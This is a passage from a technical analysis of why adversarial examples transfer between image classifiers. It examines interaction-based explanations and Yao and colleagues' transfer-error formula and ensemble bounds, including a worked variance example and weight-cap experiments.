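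The experimental support is more direct. On 50 ImageNet images, examples with smaller interactions transferred better between ResNets and DenseNets in both directions, even though all the changes to an image had the same length. Penalising interactions during the attack also improved transfer. But LGV's single saved networks are a problem for this account too. Their adversarial examples are flatter, and if those examples also have smaller interactions, they should transfer better than the base network's, but they generally don't.

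### The theory of ensemble transfer error

Yao and colleagues base their advice to choose strong and diverse surrogates on a formula for the transfer error, which is the gap in expected loss between an example x and the best example x\* within the budget. For squared-error loss, the formula is

$$\mathrm{TE}(x) = L_P(x^{*}) - \big(\bar f(x) - y\big)^2 - \mathrm{Var}_{\theta}\big(f(\theta; x)\big), \qquad \bar f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,[f(\theta; x)].$$

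They call the second term vulnerability and the third diversity. But the variance here is across the possible targets on the finished example, and the choice of surrogates affects it only by changing the example.

Higher variance can also coincide with fewer successes. Suppose the correct label is +1, a negative output is an error, and there are two equally likely targets. If both output −1, the expected loss is 4 and the example fools both. If they instead output +1 and −3, the average prediction is still −1, but the variance is 4 and the expected loss rises to 8. The transfer error is lower, yet the example fools only one target. In experiments with up to 18 surrogates, Yao and colleagues found that adding surrogates consistently raised the success rate, even though the variance sometimes fell on CIFAR-10.

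Their upper bound on the transfer error is more relevant to virtual ensembles. One of its two terms shrinks as the networks' weights get smaller. In the simple networks of the theory, small weights also limit how quickly the output can change with the image, so this term is compatible with the smoothing explanation. As with flatness, shrinking the weights helps only up to a point. When Yao and colleagues capped the size of the weights, the attack worked best at a moderate cap, where accuracy under attack was 78%, compared with 92% at the tightest cap and 80% at the loosest.

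The other term is the one that can stop shrinking when the surrogates share a base network. For one choice of the theory's parameters, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{18\,\beta^2 \ln H + 36\,\beta^2 \ln(4\sqrt2/\delta)}{N}},$$

where β is now the largest possible loss, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and H again measures the dependence among the N surrogates. For N exact copies of one network, whose weights could have had any of t equally likely settings, ln H = (N − 1) ln t.

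Yao and colleagues also consider ensembles between full independence and exact copies, in which some members are fixed and the rest are free to vary. Their dependence term vanishes if the number of fixed members grows more slowly than N, but they don't show that it vanishes if fixed members remain a constant share of the ensemble. Perturbed copies of one network are probably closer to the second case, since every new copy depends on the same base.

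The bound is much too loose to predict how many copies are worth making. Even with independent surrogates and a 5% chance of failure, this term alone exceeds the largest possible loss unless there are more than 170 networks.
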